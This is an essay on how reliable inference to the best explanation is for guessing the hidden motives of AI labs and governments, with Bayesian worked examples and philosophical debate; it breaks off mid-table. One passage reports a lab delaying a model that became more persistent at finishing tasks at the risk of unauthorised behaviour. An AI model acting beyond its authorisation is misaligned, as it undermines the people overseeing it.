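# How reliable is explanatory-fit reasoning for inferring the hidden motives of AI labs and governments?

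## What explanatory-fit reasoning is and how its reliability can be measured

Inference to the best explanation (IBE), which philosophers also call abduction, means concluding that a hypothesis is true, or probably true, because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals do. Explanatory fit is how well a hypothesis, if true, would explain the evidence. Outsiders often reason this way about AI companies and governments. When a lab delays a product or an agency goes quiet, they ask which motive would best explain what they have seen, take it to be the real one, and often use it to predict the institution's next move. A motive is hidden if the institution has not stated it, or has stated a different one.

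Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give an example in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* Someone finds footprints by the window and the laptop missing. A burglar may have taken it, or a friend may have borrowed it and left through the window. Burglary explains the scene better, so the householder tentatively accepts it, then drops it when the friend sends an apology. The conclusion was false even though the reasoning was sensible. Any inference to the best explanation can fail this way, so we need to know how often it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) defines a rule of inference as reliable if it mostly leads from true premises to true conclusions.

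Gilbert Harman gave inference to the best explanation (IBE) its name in 1965. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, stresses that in Harman's version a hypothesis must beat its rivals, because several incompatible hypotheses will usually explain the same facts. Charles Peirce, who coined the word "abduction", had described a weaker step. If a hypothesis would make a surprising fact a matter of course, there is reason to *suspect* that the hypothesis is true. Dellsén gives the example of a flame that dies in a vacuum. The oxygen theory of burning leads one to expect this, but so does the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air. Peirce's step cannot choose between the two theories, but Harman's can, by favoring the one that is simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc, or explains more. These features are called explanatory virtues.

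A good deal of commentary on AI labs takes Peirce's step and then announces Harman's conclusion. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their stated reason was safety, even at a cost to growth. Ten days later Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, passed on another reading from the journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols. As an IBE, it runs like this:

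1. Companies that had been racing one another called for a slowdown.
2. If they wanted to save research money and stop smaller rivals from catching up, the call would make sense.
3. That motive explains the call better than worry about safety does.
4. So the companies called for a slowdown, at least probably, to save money and hold off rivals.

Vaughan-Nichols was more careful, writing only that the companies "may hope" for such an effect. The inference depends mainly on step 3, which people tend to leave out. Other explanations also fit the call reasonably well. The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) pointed to the share listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that Chinese critics called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

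### Motive, prediction and stated reason

Someone who says the slowdown is "really about money" may be claiming up to three things: that money was the motive, that the labs will now act to save money, and that the safety reason is false. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence.

A prediction can be right even if it rests on the wrong motive. A lab that fears accidents and a lab that wants to save cash may both train fewer large models next year, so a drop in training would not show which kind of lab it was. A prediction based on the right motive can also fail, because institutions do not always get what they want. The labs' proposal depended on cooperation between rival companies and between countries, and President Trump rejected it because he feared losing ground to China.

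A stated reason can be true even when there is also a hidden motive. An executive can be frightened of the next model and also pleased to spend less on it. Tangermann's subtitle ("Genuine concern or safety theater?") presents the two as alternatives, as does The Conversation's headline about whether the move is a safety pause or a strategic retreat, but both explanations could be true.

Believing the stated reason is arguably also an inference to the best explanation (IBE). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jonathan Adler's view that the best explanation of why someone asserts something is normally that they believe it on responsible grounds and want the hearer to believe it too. So a sceptic and a trusting reader may be using the same method but disagree about whether a company's press statement is a normal case.

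### Why labs and governments are hard to read

Much of the evidence about the motives of AI labs and governments is secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, described dealings between the Trump administration and the AI labs that were in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. The talks began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. interstice (2026), in a repost of the article under the same title on the forum LessWrong, highlighted that the NSA had also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. Outsiders trying to explain a lab's behaviour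 that autumn did not have this information.

A lab also contains many people with different aims. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarised reporting, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The debate included whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. If a launch is delayed during such a debate, one manager may have agreed out of fear, another to save computing power and a third to end the argument, so the lab may have no single motive for the delay.

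Institutions also make statements to create an impression. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* that OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet the president in Washington. Either real caution or a wish to look careful that week could explain it.

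The same doubt applies to warnings about models too powerful to release. In *“模型太强而不敢发布”？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) noted that some of the public see such warnings as boastful marketing. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had recently postponed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of one model to strengthen its safeguards. A delay costs far more than a warning, so it is better evidence of real concern, though outsiders know about this delay only because the company told them.

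### The postponed launch: an illustrative example

Suppose a lab postpones a model launch and gives no reason. The case is invented and its numbers are illustrative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows what fit can and cannot settle. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which combines the prior and the likelihood. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. Likelihood is a fair stand-in for fit. Dellsén suggests that, other things equal, a theory that gives an event a higher probability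 explains it more strongly.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety problem | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary engineering or compute delay | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.41 |
| Secret government request | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Catch-all: something not listed | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.14 |

(The posteriors add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

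A lab under a secret request would have to stop and could not say why, so a silent postponement is close to what one would expect. It is less expected from an engineering delay, since the lab might make up the time or mention the problem. The secret request therefore fits the silent postponement much better, but it is still far less probable than an engineering delay.

The silence raises the probability of the request from 0.05 to 0.15. But the engineering delay started out twelve times as likely as the request, and the silence is only 4.5 times as likely under the request as under the delay, so the delay remains more likely. Anyone who names the best-fitting motive in such a case will be wrong about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 per cent for anyone who names the most likely one.

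So a great deal depends on the priors. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparison class of similar past cases. The rate depends on which cases one counts as similar. The Conversation's discussion of the slowdown includes two very different examples. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists did much to keep DNA research from running ahead of what they understood about its risks. Before the Boeing 737 Max disaster, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. A reader who classes the labs with Asilomar will start out much more trusting than one who classes them with Boeing, and neither choice is obviously right.

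A modest change in the priors can change which hypothesis is most probable. After reading VandeHei's report, someone might decide that secret requests are less rare than they had thought, and move 0.10 of prior probability from the engineering delay to the government request. With the same likelihoods, the government request, which fits the evidence best, also becomes the most probable hypothesis at 0.37, followed by the engineering delay at 0.27, the safety problem at 0.25 and the catch-all at 0.11.

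The catch-all's likelihood is the least certain number in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a hypothesis that merely denies all the others makes no concrete predictions, so 0.2 is little more than a guess. But leaving the catch-all out is worse. The probability of the engineering delay would rise to 0.47 and that of the request to 0.18 without any new evidence, and the true explanation might not be on the list (philosophers call such a list a bad lot).

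A forecast of what the lab will do next has to use every explanation in the table, weighted by its posterior probability. Suppose the chance of a launch within a month is 0.3 if there is a safety problem, 0.7 if there is an ordinary engineering delay, 0.1 if the government has made a secret request, and 0.4 otherwise. The weighted average is about 0.45. Someone who has settled on the secret request will forecast 0.1, and someone who has settled on the engineering delay will forecast 0.7, because each ignores the other explanations.

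### Calibration and the Brier score

To find out whether someone's probabilities deserve trust, one compares many of them with what happened. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of the things a well-calibrated person rates at 70 per cent, about 70 per cent occur. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. (Some tournaments add up the gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the figure.)

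Suppose a commentator makes ten claims about AI labs, each with 90 per cent confidence, and six are true. The squared error is 0.01 (0.1²) for each true claim and 0.81 (0.9²) for each false one, so the Brier score, which is the average, is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Saying "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25, so the commentator did worse than someone with no opinion, despite being right more often than not. Stating 60 per cent confidence in each claim would have scored 0.24.

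That last figure is perfectly calibrated but hardly better than a guess. Calibration alone does not show that a person can tell true claims from false ones. To score much lower, the commentator would have to give the six true claims higher probabilities than the four false ones.

### Why motive claims are hard to score

Both measures require a known outcome, which is available for launch dates but seldom for motives. Without VandeHei's sources, a guess in August 2026 that the government was secretly asking labs to hold back would have remained unverified. Even with his report, it is unclear whether every lab paused. The known cases come from leaks, lawsuits and reporting, and they may not resemble the rest. If scandalous motives are disclosed more often than dull ones, a score based on disclosed cases will overstate the accuracy of suspicious people.

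Several motives may also operate at once. The table treats its hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but a lab could have both a safety problem and a government request, and the request could be about that very problem. A scorer then has to decide which motive was the main one, usually by asking whether the launch would have been delayed without it. Scorers can rarely tell from documents, and two executives in the same meeting might give different answers. Prediction markets have a similar problem with "why" questions.

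One way around this is to score the predictions that a motive claim implies, but this works only when rival motives imply different predictions. In the example, a launch within a month would be strong evidence for the engineering delay (0.7) over the secret request (0.1), but would do little to separate a safety problem (0.3) from the catch-all (0.4). Claims that a stated reason is insincere are even harder to score, because a sincere reason can be mistaken. Evidence that the model was safe would not show that Jain, or anyone else at OpenAI, thought so when the company delayed it.

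## Philosophical arguments for and against trusting the best explanation

Philosophers have argued about inference to the best explanation (IBE) since the 1960s, mostly with examples from physics, medicine and household mysteries. Unlike nature, labs and governments sometimes try to mislead the people who study them, which changes how several of the philosophers' arguments work.

### Harman's case

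Harman (1965), in *La inferencia a la mejor explicación* (a Spanish translation of his paper), argued against the view that people learn from experience by counting, so that after seeing only As that are Bs, they conclude that all As are Bs. He gave cases that counting does not seem to cover. A detective decides that the butler did it, a physicist infers that atoms exist, and someone who sees a hand jerk away from a hot stove infers pain. The physicist, for example, has no past observations of atoms together with the data to count.

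Harman also argued that generalizing from observed cases is a kind of IBE. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others concludes that all elephants are grey because that best explains the sightings. Harman held that such an inference is legitimate only if "all As are Bs" is a better hypothesis, on all the evidence, than its rivals. One rival he mentions is that somebody is biasing the sample to make us believe the generalization. Zoologists can usually ignore that possibility, but readers of a lab's published safety tests can't, because the lab chooses which tests to publish.

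Like Adler, Harman treated trust in testimony as an inference to the best explanation. We lose confidence in a witness if another explanation of his words turns up, for example that he has a lot to gain from being believed. An executive whose company is preparing to list its shares is such a witness. Under Harman's rule, both the sceptic and the trusting reader have to reject the alternative explanations before drawing a conclusion, and self-interest and secrecy make that hard.

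He later added conditions that bear on secret institutions:

- In the 1965 paper, a belief that rests on a false intermediate step is not knowledge, even if it is true. Harman reads a notice that Stuart Hampshire will give a paper in Princeton tonight, and concludes that Hampshire will give a paper somewhere. The organisers cancelled weeks ago, but Hampshire happens to be speaking in New York. Someone who correctly predicts a delayed launch because of an imagined government request has been lucky in the same way.
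- In an extract from his book *Thought*, Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, required the conclusion to include the claim that there is no undermining evidence. Outsiders can seldom add that about an agency whose files they know to be closed.
- Harman (1989), in *Competition for Evidential Support*, conceded that nobody had worked out when two hypotheses compete, and that competitors need not contradict each other. Money and fear, as explanations of the labs' call for a slowdown, are an example.

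### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished two senses of the "best" explanation. An explanation is *likely* when the evidence makes it probable, and *lovely* when it would provide a lot of understanding if true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is likely but not lovely. Lipton's example of a lovely but unlikely explanation was a conspiracy theory, which would, if true, explain many apparently unrelated events by tracing them to a single source.

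The interesting claim in inference to the best explanation (IBE) is that people can judge an explanation's "loveliness", or how well it explains the facts, and learn from this how probable it is. If IBE meant only inferring the likeliest explanation, it would be correct but useless. A seminar handout, *Inference to the Best Explanation*, quotes Lipton's remark that this reading is "perilously similar to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals".

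Lipton himself asked why an explanation's loveliness, meaning how much understanding it would provide, should be a guide to its truth. He named the worry after Voltaire, who mocked the idea that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Physics offers a partial answer, since theories that unified many phenomena, such as Newton's, went on to predict things nobody had looked for. Unity is a much less clear sign of truth in explanations of an organisation's behaviour. A single motive that accounts for a lab's delay, its hiring and its lobbying is lovelier than three unconnected reasons, but three departments may well have acted separately. Press offices also produce lovely explanations, so a story that makes sense of everything may have been designed to do so.

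### The bad-lot argument

Bas van Fraassen published the most influential objection in 1989. Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, quotes the central passage, which runs roughly as follows:

1. IBE picks the best of the hypotheses that people have actually come up with.
2. Nobody can compare these with hypotheses that no one has proposed.
3. So the winner may be the best of a bad lot, meaning a list that does not contain the truth.
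4. To believe something is at least to think it more likely true than not.
5. So anyone who believes the winner must already think that the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it.
6. Nothing in IBE gives a reason to think so.

Step 5 is a matter of arithmetic. If H is on the list, then

Pr(H) = Pr(the list contains the truth) × Pr(H | the list contains the truth)

If we give a list of explanations a 60 per cent chance of containing the true one, the best explanation on the list is more likely true than not only if it has more than five-sixths of the list's total probability (0.5 / 0.6). If that chance is below 50 per cent, the best explanation is probably false, however much better it is than the others on the list.

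Van Fraassen also argued that many theories nobody has formulated would explain the evidence as well as our best one. Most of them must be false, since they disagree with each other, so we should treat our best theory as a random draw from a set of mostly false theories. This seems too strong to me as a general claim about science, but deception makes it more plausible when we are inferring motives. A lab might announce a delay because it is frightened of its model, because it wants to look frightened, or because it wants its rivals to think it has something frightening. Each further possible deception adds hypotheses that fit the same announcement.

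In another respect, outsiders are better off than physicists were before quantum mechanics. Those physicists lacked the concepts that the right theory needed, whereas people who wonder about a lab already know the general kinds of motive, such as money, fear, rivalry, legal duty and confusion. In August 2026 anybody could have thought of a secret request from the NSA, but they lacked the particulars and any evidence for them. So outsiders can list nearly all the broad kinds of motive, but they have no hope of listing all the specific ones. Broad hypotheses predict very little, though. "Some commercial reason" is probably true in a large share of cases, but nobody can use it to predict when the product will ship.

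### Lipton's and Schupbach's defences

Lipton had two replies, and Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, rejects both.

Lipton's simpler idea was to compare a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén objects that any hypothesis that explains anything would beat its negation, which makes the comparison worthless. For example, "someone broke in" explains a house's broken lock and missing valuables, while "nobody broke in" explains nothing. Similarly, "the lab paused because of a secret request" and "the lab paused because of blackmail" would each beat their negations.

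Lipton also argued that van Fraassen's position was unstable. Van Fraassen allows that scientists can rank the theories they have. But Lipton argued that they could not rank theories well unless their background beliefs were roughly true, and those beliefs came from earlier inventing and ranking of theories. So scientists must be good at coming up with true theories. Dellsén replies that "ranking well" has two meanings. If it means ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them, people can do it even with badly false background beliefs, because evidence can mislead. But nobody can reliably rank theories by how close they are to the truth. For example, when Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift, geologists arguably had better evidence for the false theory that continents are fixed.

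I find Dellsén's distinction even more useful for institutions than for geology. Wegener's opponents had incomplete evidence, but nobody had arranged it to favour fixed continents. Much of the evidence outsiders have about a lab comes from the lab itself, so they can weigh it perfectly and still rank the hypotheses in the order the lab would like.

Schupbach defends IBE differently, by separating the form of an inference from the material that people put into it. If Bill comes home late, knocks things over and slurs his words, drunkenness explains his behaviour better than a sudden cognitive disorder or pretence does. The list of hypotheses is material, and a bad list is no more a flaw in IBE than a false premise is a flaw in deductive logic. Schupbach says that if the bad-lot argument worked, it would work against every form of inference.

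Dellsén answers that the hypotheses on the list are not premises. Suppose I hear scratching in the wall and my cheese disappears. I consider three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. Both premises are true, since the cheese did disappear and the prank is the best explanation on my list. Yet the conclusion is improbable, because I left mice off the list. A valid deduction from true premises cannot go wrong in this way.

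Schupbach could say that we should judge inference to the best explanation (IBE) on the assumption that the list of hypotheses contains the truth. Dellsén shows that the same assumption would justify an obviously bad inference. Suppose a source has proposed several hypotheses and all but the latest have failed. If we assume that one of them is true, the latest must be right. Without that assumption, a long run of failures is a reason to distrust the source. Commentary on AI labs has similar cases, such as a commentator who offers a fifth theory about a company after four have failed.

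Schupbach leaves room for a narrower objection, that particular people in particular debates tend to start from bad lists of candidate explanations. This is the objection that matters to a reader deciding whether to believe a theory about a lab, and defending the form of the inference does not answer it.

### Stricter rules

Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey describes a man who wakes to a filthy kitchen. He is angry with one of his two flatmates and does not consider that the other might have made the mess. The simple version of IBE lets him blame the first flatmate, since that is the only explanation he has thought of. Davey proposes comparing a hypothesis with all the explanations that are *easily available*, including ones the man would think of if he calmed down or asked a knowledgeable friend.

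That is not enough, as Davey shows with a search for Bigfoot in a large and unfamiliar forest. The searcher tries by day and by night, in winter and in summer, and hides cameras. He finds nothing, and the best available explanation is that there is no Bigfoot. But he and all the experts know so little about the forest that tomorrow's discoveries might overturn the ranking. So Davey adds a second condition. One may believe H only with good reason to think both that

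- H is the best of all the easily available explanations, and
- H would remain the best if inquiry were to continue freely.

The word "freely" matters a lot for secret institutions. Davey imagines a dictator who bans research, so that the current best explanation is certain never to be replaced. The ban does not make that explanation more believable, because what matters is whether it would survive if people could investigate. But if an asteroid destroyed Bigfoot's forest, a justified belief would become easier to reach, because no inquiry could go further. By this standard, a lab's refusal to release its records does not make an outsider's conclusion more justified, though a fire that destroyed them might. While the records exist, the outsider needs a reason to think the theory would survive subpoenas, interviews and full access to the files, and few theories about current lab behaviour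 come with one. An explanation of the labs' caution in the summer of 2026 that left out the NSA's requests would not have survived.

Davey admits that evidence strong enough to satisfy both conditions may already support H directly, in which case IBE adds nothing. The rule is safe, but perhaps only because it applies when the evidence already supports H.

A more popular repair is to require that the best explanation also be "good enough". Alan Musgrave proposed this in 1988, and Lipton at times seemed to agree. Dellsén, in *Explanatory Consolidation*, finds three faults with treating "good enough" as a minimum score for simplicity, scope and the other explanatory virtues:

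- Nobody knows how to measure the score. Astronomers could see that the sun-centred model was simpler than the earth-centred one, but neither model had an amount of simplicity that they could compare with a pass mark.
- Scientists often hesitate over a theory that is plainly better than one they used to accept. If the old theory passed, the new one should pass too.
- A pass mark high enough to exclude every possible rival would make comparison pointless. A lower one would let the bad-lot problem back in.

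Dellsén illustrates hesitation with Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a transverse wave. By 1819 physicists could see that it explained more than Newton's particle theory did, including a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow that nobody had expected. Yet David Brewster and other British physicists used it only as a "temporary auxiliary" for a decade or more. Dellsén argues that they hesitated because a better theory shows people how much they had been overlooking, which gives them a reason to expect further surprises.

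The same thing should happen to readers of VandeHei's report on the NSA. It gives them a new explanation for some of what the labs did, and it shows that their earlier lists of explanations were missing something large. They should become more confident in the new explanation than in the old ones, but less confident that they have now heard every explanation.

### Leaving room for the unlisted

The obvious way to guarantee that the list contains the truth is to add a catch-all, as in the example of the postponed launch. This meets step 5 of van Fraassen's argument, though at a price. Like "nobody broke in", a catch-all can never be the *best* explanation, so it only helps people who are willing to guess at its probability. (People also tend to neglect alternatives that a list leaves out, as laboratory experiments have found.)

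Dellsén's own proposal can be read as a way around the bad-lot problem. Suppose H is better than every available alternative. The optimistic explanation of this is that H is better than every alternative anybody could formulate. The pessimistic explanation is that a better alternative exists but nobody has formulated it yet. Exactly one of these explanations is true, so the pair cannot be a bad lot. The optimistic explanation gradually gains support as H explains new evidence that any rival would also have to explain, and as repeated attempts to find a better rival fail. Dellsén calls this process explanatory consolidation.

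How much a failed search counts for depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks the optimistic and pessimistic explanations equally probable, and ten reporters then look for a better account of a lab's behaviour and find none. (The numbers are invented, and assume that the reporters work independently.)

| Each reporter's chance of finding a better account, if there is one | Chance that all ten fail, if there is one | Probability that a better account exists, after ten failures |
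|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 per cent | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The top row may be realistic for an open field of science, but the bottom row is closer for a classified programme, where ten failures hardly move the probability from its starting point of 0.5. A theory about a secret agency can therefore go unchallenged for years without becoming much more credible. Secrecy also undermines the other half of consolidation, since an institution that controls the evidence can release evidence that its preferred explanation accounts for.

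When there are several decent explanations, Dellsén also suggests inferring only what they all imply. The leading accounts of how life began differ on which molecule came first, but they all imply that it was a nucleic acid, so biologists can infer that much. In the postponed launch, the most probable hypothesis was an engineering delay, at 0.41. But a safety problem (0.31) and a secret request (0.15) have a combined probability of 0.46. If such requests concern dangerous capabilities, both hypotheses imply that somebody with the power to stop the launch thought the model was dangerous, so that claim is more probable than an engineering delay.

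Dellsén concludes that none of the attempts to dismiss the bad-lot argument succeeds, and that IBE justifies only treating the best available explanation as a working hypothesis, which people use to decide what to investigate next. This is close to Peirce's original idea. A reporter can reasonably follow up the best explanation of a lab's silence even if it is probably false, but an investor or legislator who has to act on it needs to know how probable it is.

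### Does explaining add anything to the evidence?

The bad-lot argument concerns hypotheses that are missing from the list. William Roche and Elliott Sober raised a separate problem that would remain even if the list were complete. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the following proposition:

E: if H and O were true, H would explain O.

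They then claim that

Pr(H | O and E) = Pr(H | O)

They claim that once you know O and have worked out how probable it makes H, learning E (that H would explain O) should not change that probability. They say that O "screens off" E from H, and others call this the screening-off thesis.

Roche and Sober use smoking as their example. Let O be that a certain person developed lung cancer after the age of 50, and H that this person had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes by then. Suppose, to use an illustrative figure of my own, that 800 out of every 1,000 such patients had smoked that much. Then Pr(H | O) is about 0.8. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that smoking might not explain the cancer, because one gene might cause both a taste for cigarettes and the disease. Fisher was wrong, but Roche and Sober point out that the estimate would be the same if he had been right, because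 800 out of 1,000 patients would still have smoked that much.

They add that two facts can be evidence for each other even when only one explains the other. Smoking is evidence of later cancer, and cancer is evidence of earlier smoking, but smoking explains cancer and not the other way around. They accept that explanation matters when somebody intervenes. If smoking causes cancer, persuading people to stop will reduce cancer, but if Fisher was right, it will not.

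Both points apply to motives. In the postponed launch, the silence raised the probability of a secret request to 0.15. That figure already accounts for how likely silence would be if there had been a request, so a commentator who raises it again because the request "would explain everything" has counted the same fact twice. Van Fraassen had already attacked such bonuses with an argument about bets that are certain to lose money, but Roche and Sober's argument does not rely on bets. If labs tended to make safety pledges before share listings, one could predict pledges from listings without knowing why, but to predict whether the pledges would stop if the listings fell through, one would need to know whether the listings had caused them.

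Learning E does seem to change the probability in some cases. Suppose outsiders think that half of all government requests would stop a launch and the other half would not affect the schedule. The likelihood of a silent postponement, given a request, is then the average of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55, and the posterior probability of a request is 0.10 instead of 0.15. If they then learn that any such request would have stopped the launch, the posterior returns to 0.15. Roche and Sober can accept this. They grant that learning E may also reveal how probable H makes O, and that this is relevant evidence, but they deny that H's explaining O adds anything further.

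### The replies to Roche and Sober

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied in 2014 that explanation matters in another way, by making a probability more resilient. Two people may both think there is an 80 per cent chance that a patient smoked, but a few odd cases will change the estimate less for the one who understands why smoking and cancer go together. McCain and Poston also argued that the frequency data are worth relying on only because they point to some causal process, even an unknown one. Roche and Sober still maintained in a reply the same year that explanatoriness has no further significance "once purely logical and mathematical facts are taken into account".

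Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, developed the point about frequency data into a proof that a close relative of the screening-off thesis is false. It goes like this:

1. Suppose there is no explanatory connection at all between smoking and cancer: neither causes the other, and nothing causes both.
2. Then the correlation in the records is an enormous fluke, and nobody should expect a fluke to continue.
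3. So, on that supposition, a new patient's cancer tells us nothing about whether the patient smoked.
4. But in fact the cancer does make smoking more probable.
5. So all of its force as evidence comes from the possibility that there *is* a connection, and learning that there is one must raise the probability further.

To illustrate step 5 with invented numbers, suppose 30 per cent of people smoke, the probability that a cancer patient smoked is 0.8 if there is a connection, and we are 90 per cent sure there is. The probability that this patient smoked is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If we become certain of the connection, it rises to 0.8.

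Climenhaga's result is about general connections, such as "smoking causes cancer", but Roche and Sober's E is about one person. For that case, Climenhaga shows that their equation could hold only by coincidence, and that it fails if we already know that nothing except smoking would give this person cancer. He also considers a counterexample Sober had used elsewhere, in which bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice both rise over time, so each is evidence about the other without any causal link. Climenhaga answers that each is informative only because it is evidence about the date.

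Roche and Sober responded that Climenhaga's case differs slightly from theirs. Marc Lange also defended the relevance of explanatoriness in 2017, and Roche and Sober answered him in 2019. I think the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Climenhaga accepts that both probabilities approach the observed frequency as records pile up. The explanation therefore adds almost nothing when there are enormous amounts of data, as there are in Roche and Sober's example.

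Nobody has records of a thousand silent postponements and their true causes. If we were only 50 per cent sure of the connection in the smoking example, the probability would be 0.55, and learning of the connection would raise it by 0.25 instead of 0.05. So where cases are few, as with labs and governments, it matters a lot whether there is a real link between, for example, government pressure and delayed launches. This gives explanatory reasoning only limited support, because Climenhaga shows the value of *evidence that a connection exists*, such as a document or a witness, without showing that a story becomes more probable by being satisfying.

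### Explanation as a rough guide to probability

Many philosophers now take a middle position, in which Bayes' rule sets the standard and IBE is a shortcut for people who cannot do the calculations. Lipton was among the first to suggest this, and Dellsén lists half a dozen versions. People using the shortcut judge an explanation by its simplicity and fit with what they already believe, in place of its prior probability, and by how strongly it leads them to expect the evidence, in place of its likelihood.

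The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* gives the example of grass that is wet in the morning. In New England the best explanation is rain, but in Arizona at the height of the dry season it is a sprinkler, because the priors differ. If the street is dry, a sprinkler becomes the better explanation even in New England, since rain would have wet the street too. Someone who asks which explanation is best will get the right answer in all these cases without assigning numerical probabilities.

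Roche and Sober object even to this, at least for priors. A prior is usually the posterior from earlier evidence, and they have argued that explanatoriness does not affect posteriors. Before there is any evidence, they see no reason to favour a hypothesis for what it would explain. For example, the hypothesis that someone smoked heavily explains a lot if that person gets cancer and much less if not, and we do not yet know which. Sober has also argued that the legitimate uses of simplicity in science rest on empirical assumptions.

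If Sober is right about simplicity, explanatory-fit reasoning should work well in some fields and badly in others. It works for explaining wet grass because years of experience with rain and sprinklers have corrected people's sense of what is plausible. Their sense of what is plausible for the NSA or an AI company's board has had very little correction, and it comes partly from films. A hidden motive can also seem simple because it is a single idea, although it may require dozens of employees to keep quiet. Each employee who must keep quiet lowers the explanation's prior probability, and people judging by explanatory fit can easily overlook this.

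### The only explanation left

James Woodward contrasts the best explanation with the only explanation left. Alexander Bird calls inferring the latter "inference to the only explanation". It does not depend on loveliness, because the reasoner has eliminated the rivals and has nothing to rank. The book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* raises the possibility that in typical cases of inference to the best explanation nobody can eliminate all the rivals, so people who use it lack sufficient grounds for their conclusions.

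Investigators can sometimes rule out explanations without listing them all. Davey takes an example from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, in which a detective uses one measurement to rule out every suspect over six feet tall without knowing who they are. Jean Perrin did something similar with Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. If anything outside the liquid were causing it, the particles would move in a coordinated pattern. They did not, so Perrin could exclude all outside causes, including those nobody had thought of.

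Outsiders can sometimes rule out explanations of an institution's behavior, and dates are their best tool. If a lab decided to postpone a model in May and the government first heard of the model in June, then the government cannot have secretly requested the delay. One reliable date would be stronger evidence than any amount of argument about which motive makes the most sense. But institutions, unlike the particles Perrin studied, can coordinate in secret and backdate memos. Ruling out an explanation this way is only as reliable as the record it depends on, which the institution often wrote.

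## Computer simulations of reasoners who favour the best explanation

A programmer who simulates an urn knows exactly what is in it, so philosophers can run a rule of reasoning on it thousands of times and count how often, and how soon, the rule leads to the truth. They can't do this for most delayed launches, because nobody can look up the true motive. With simulations, philosophers can test Roche and Sober's claim that explaining adds nothing to the evidence by giving the best explanation some extra probability and seeing whether the reasoner does better.

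### Adding a bonus to Bayes' rule

Van Fraassen sketched such a rule in 1989 in order to attack it, and the philosopher Igor Douven later made it precise and defended it. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, applies it to a set of hypotheses that exclude one another and cover every possibility:

new P(H) = [P(H) × P(E | H) + bonus] / [the sum of the same quantity over all the hypotheses]

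The hypothesis that best explains the evidence so far gets a bonus of c, and the others get no bonus. Hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus. If c is zero, this is Bayes' rule.

An urn holds three balls and is equally likely to hold two violet and one green or two green and one violet. Someone draws a violet ball. The mostly violet urn explains this better, because it gives a violet ball a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the urn is mostly violet from 0.5 to 0.667. A reasoner who adds a bonus of 0.1 to the better explanation before normalising raises it to (0.333 + 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.722. This reasoner is overconfident, because over many draws only two-thirds of the urns that yield a violet ball are mostly violet.

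In the example of the postponed launch, the secret government request fitted the silence best, so it gets the bonus:

| Hypothesis | Bayes' rule | Bonus of 0.01 | Bonus of 0.05 | Bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety problem | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Engineering or compute delay | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
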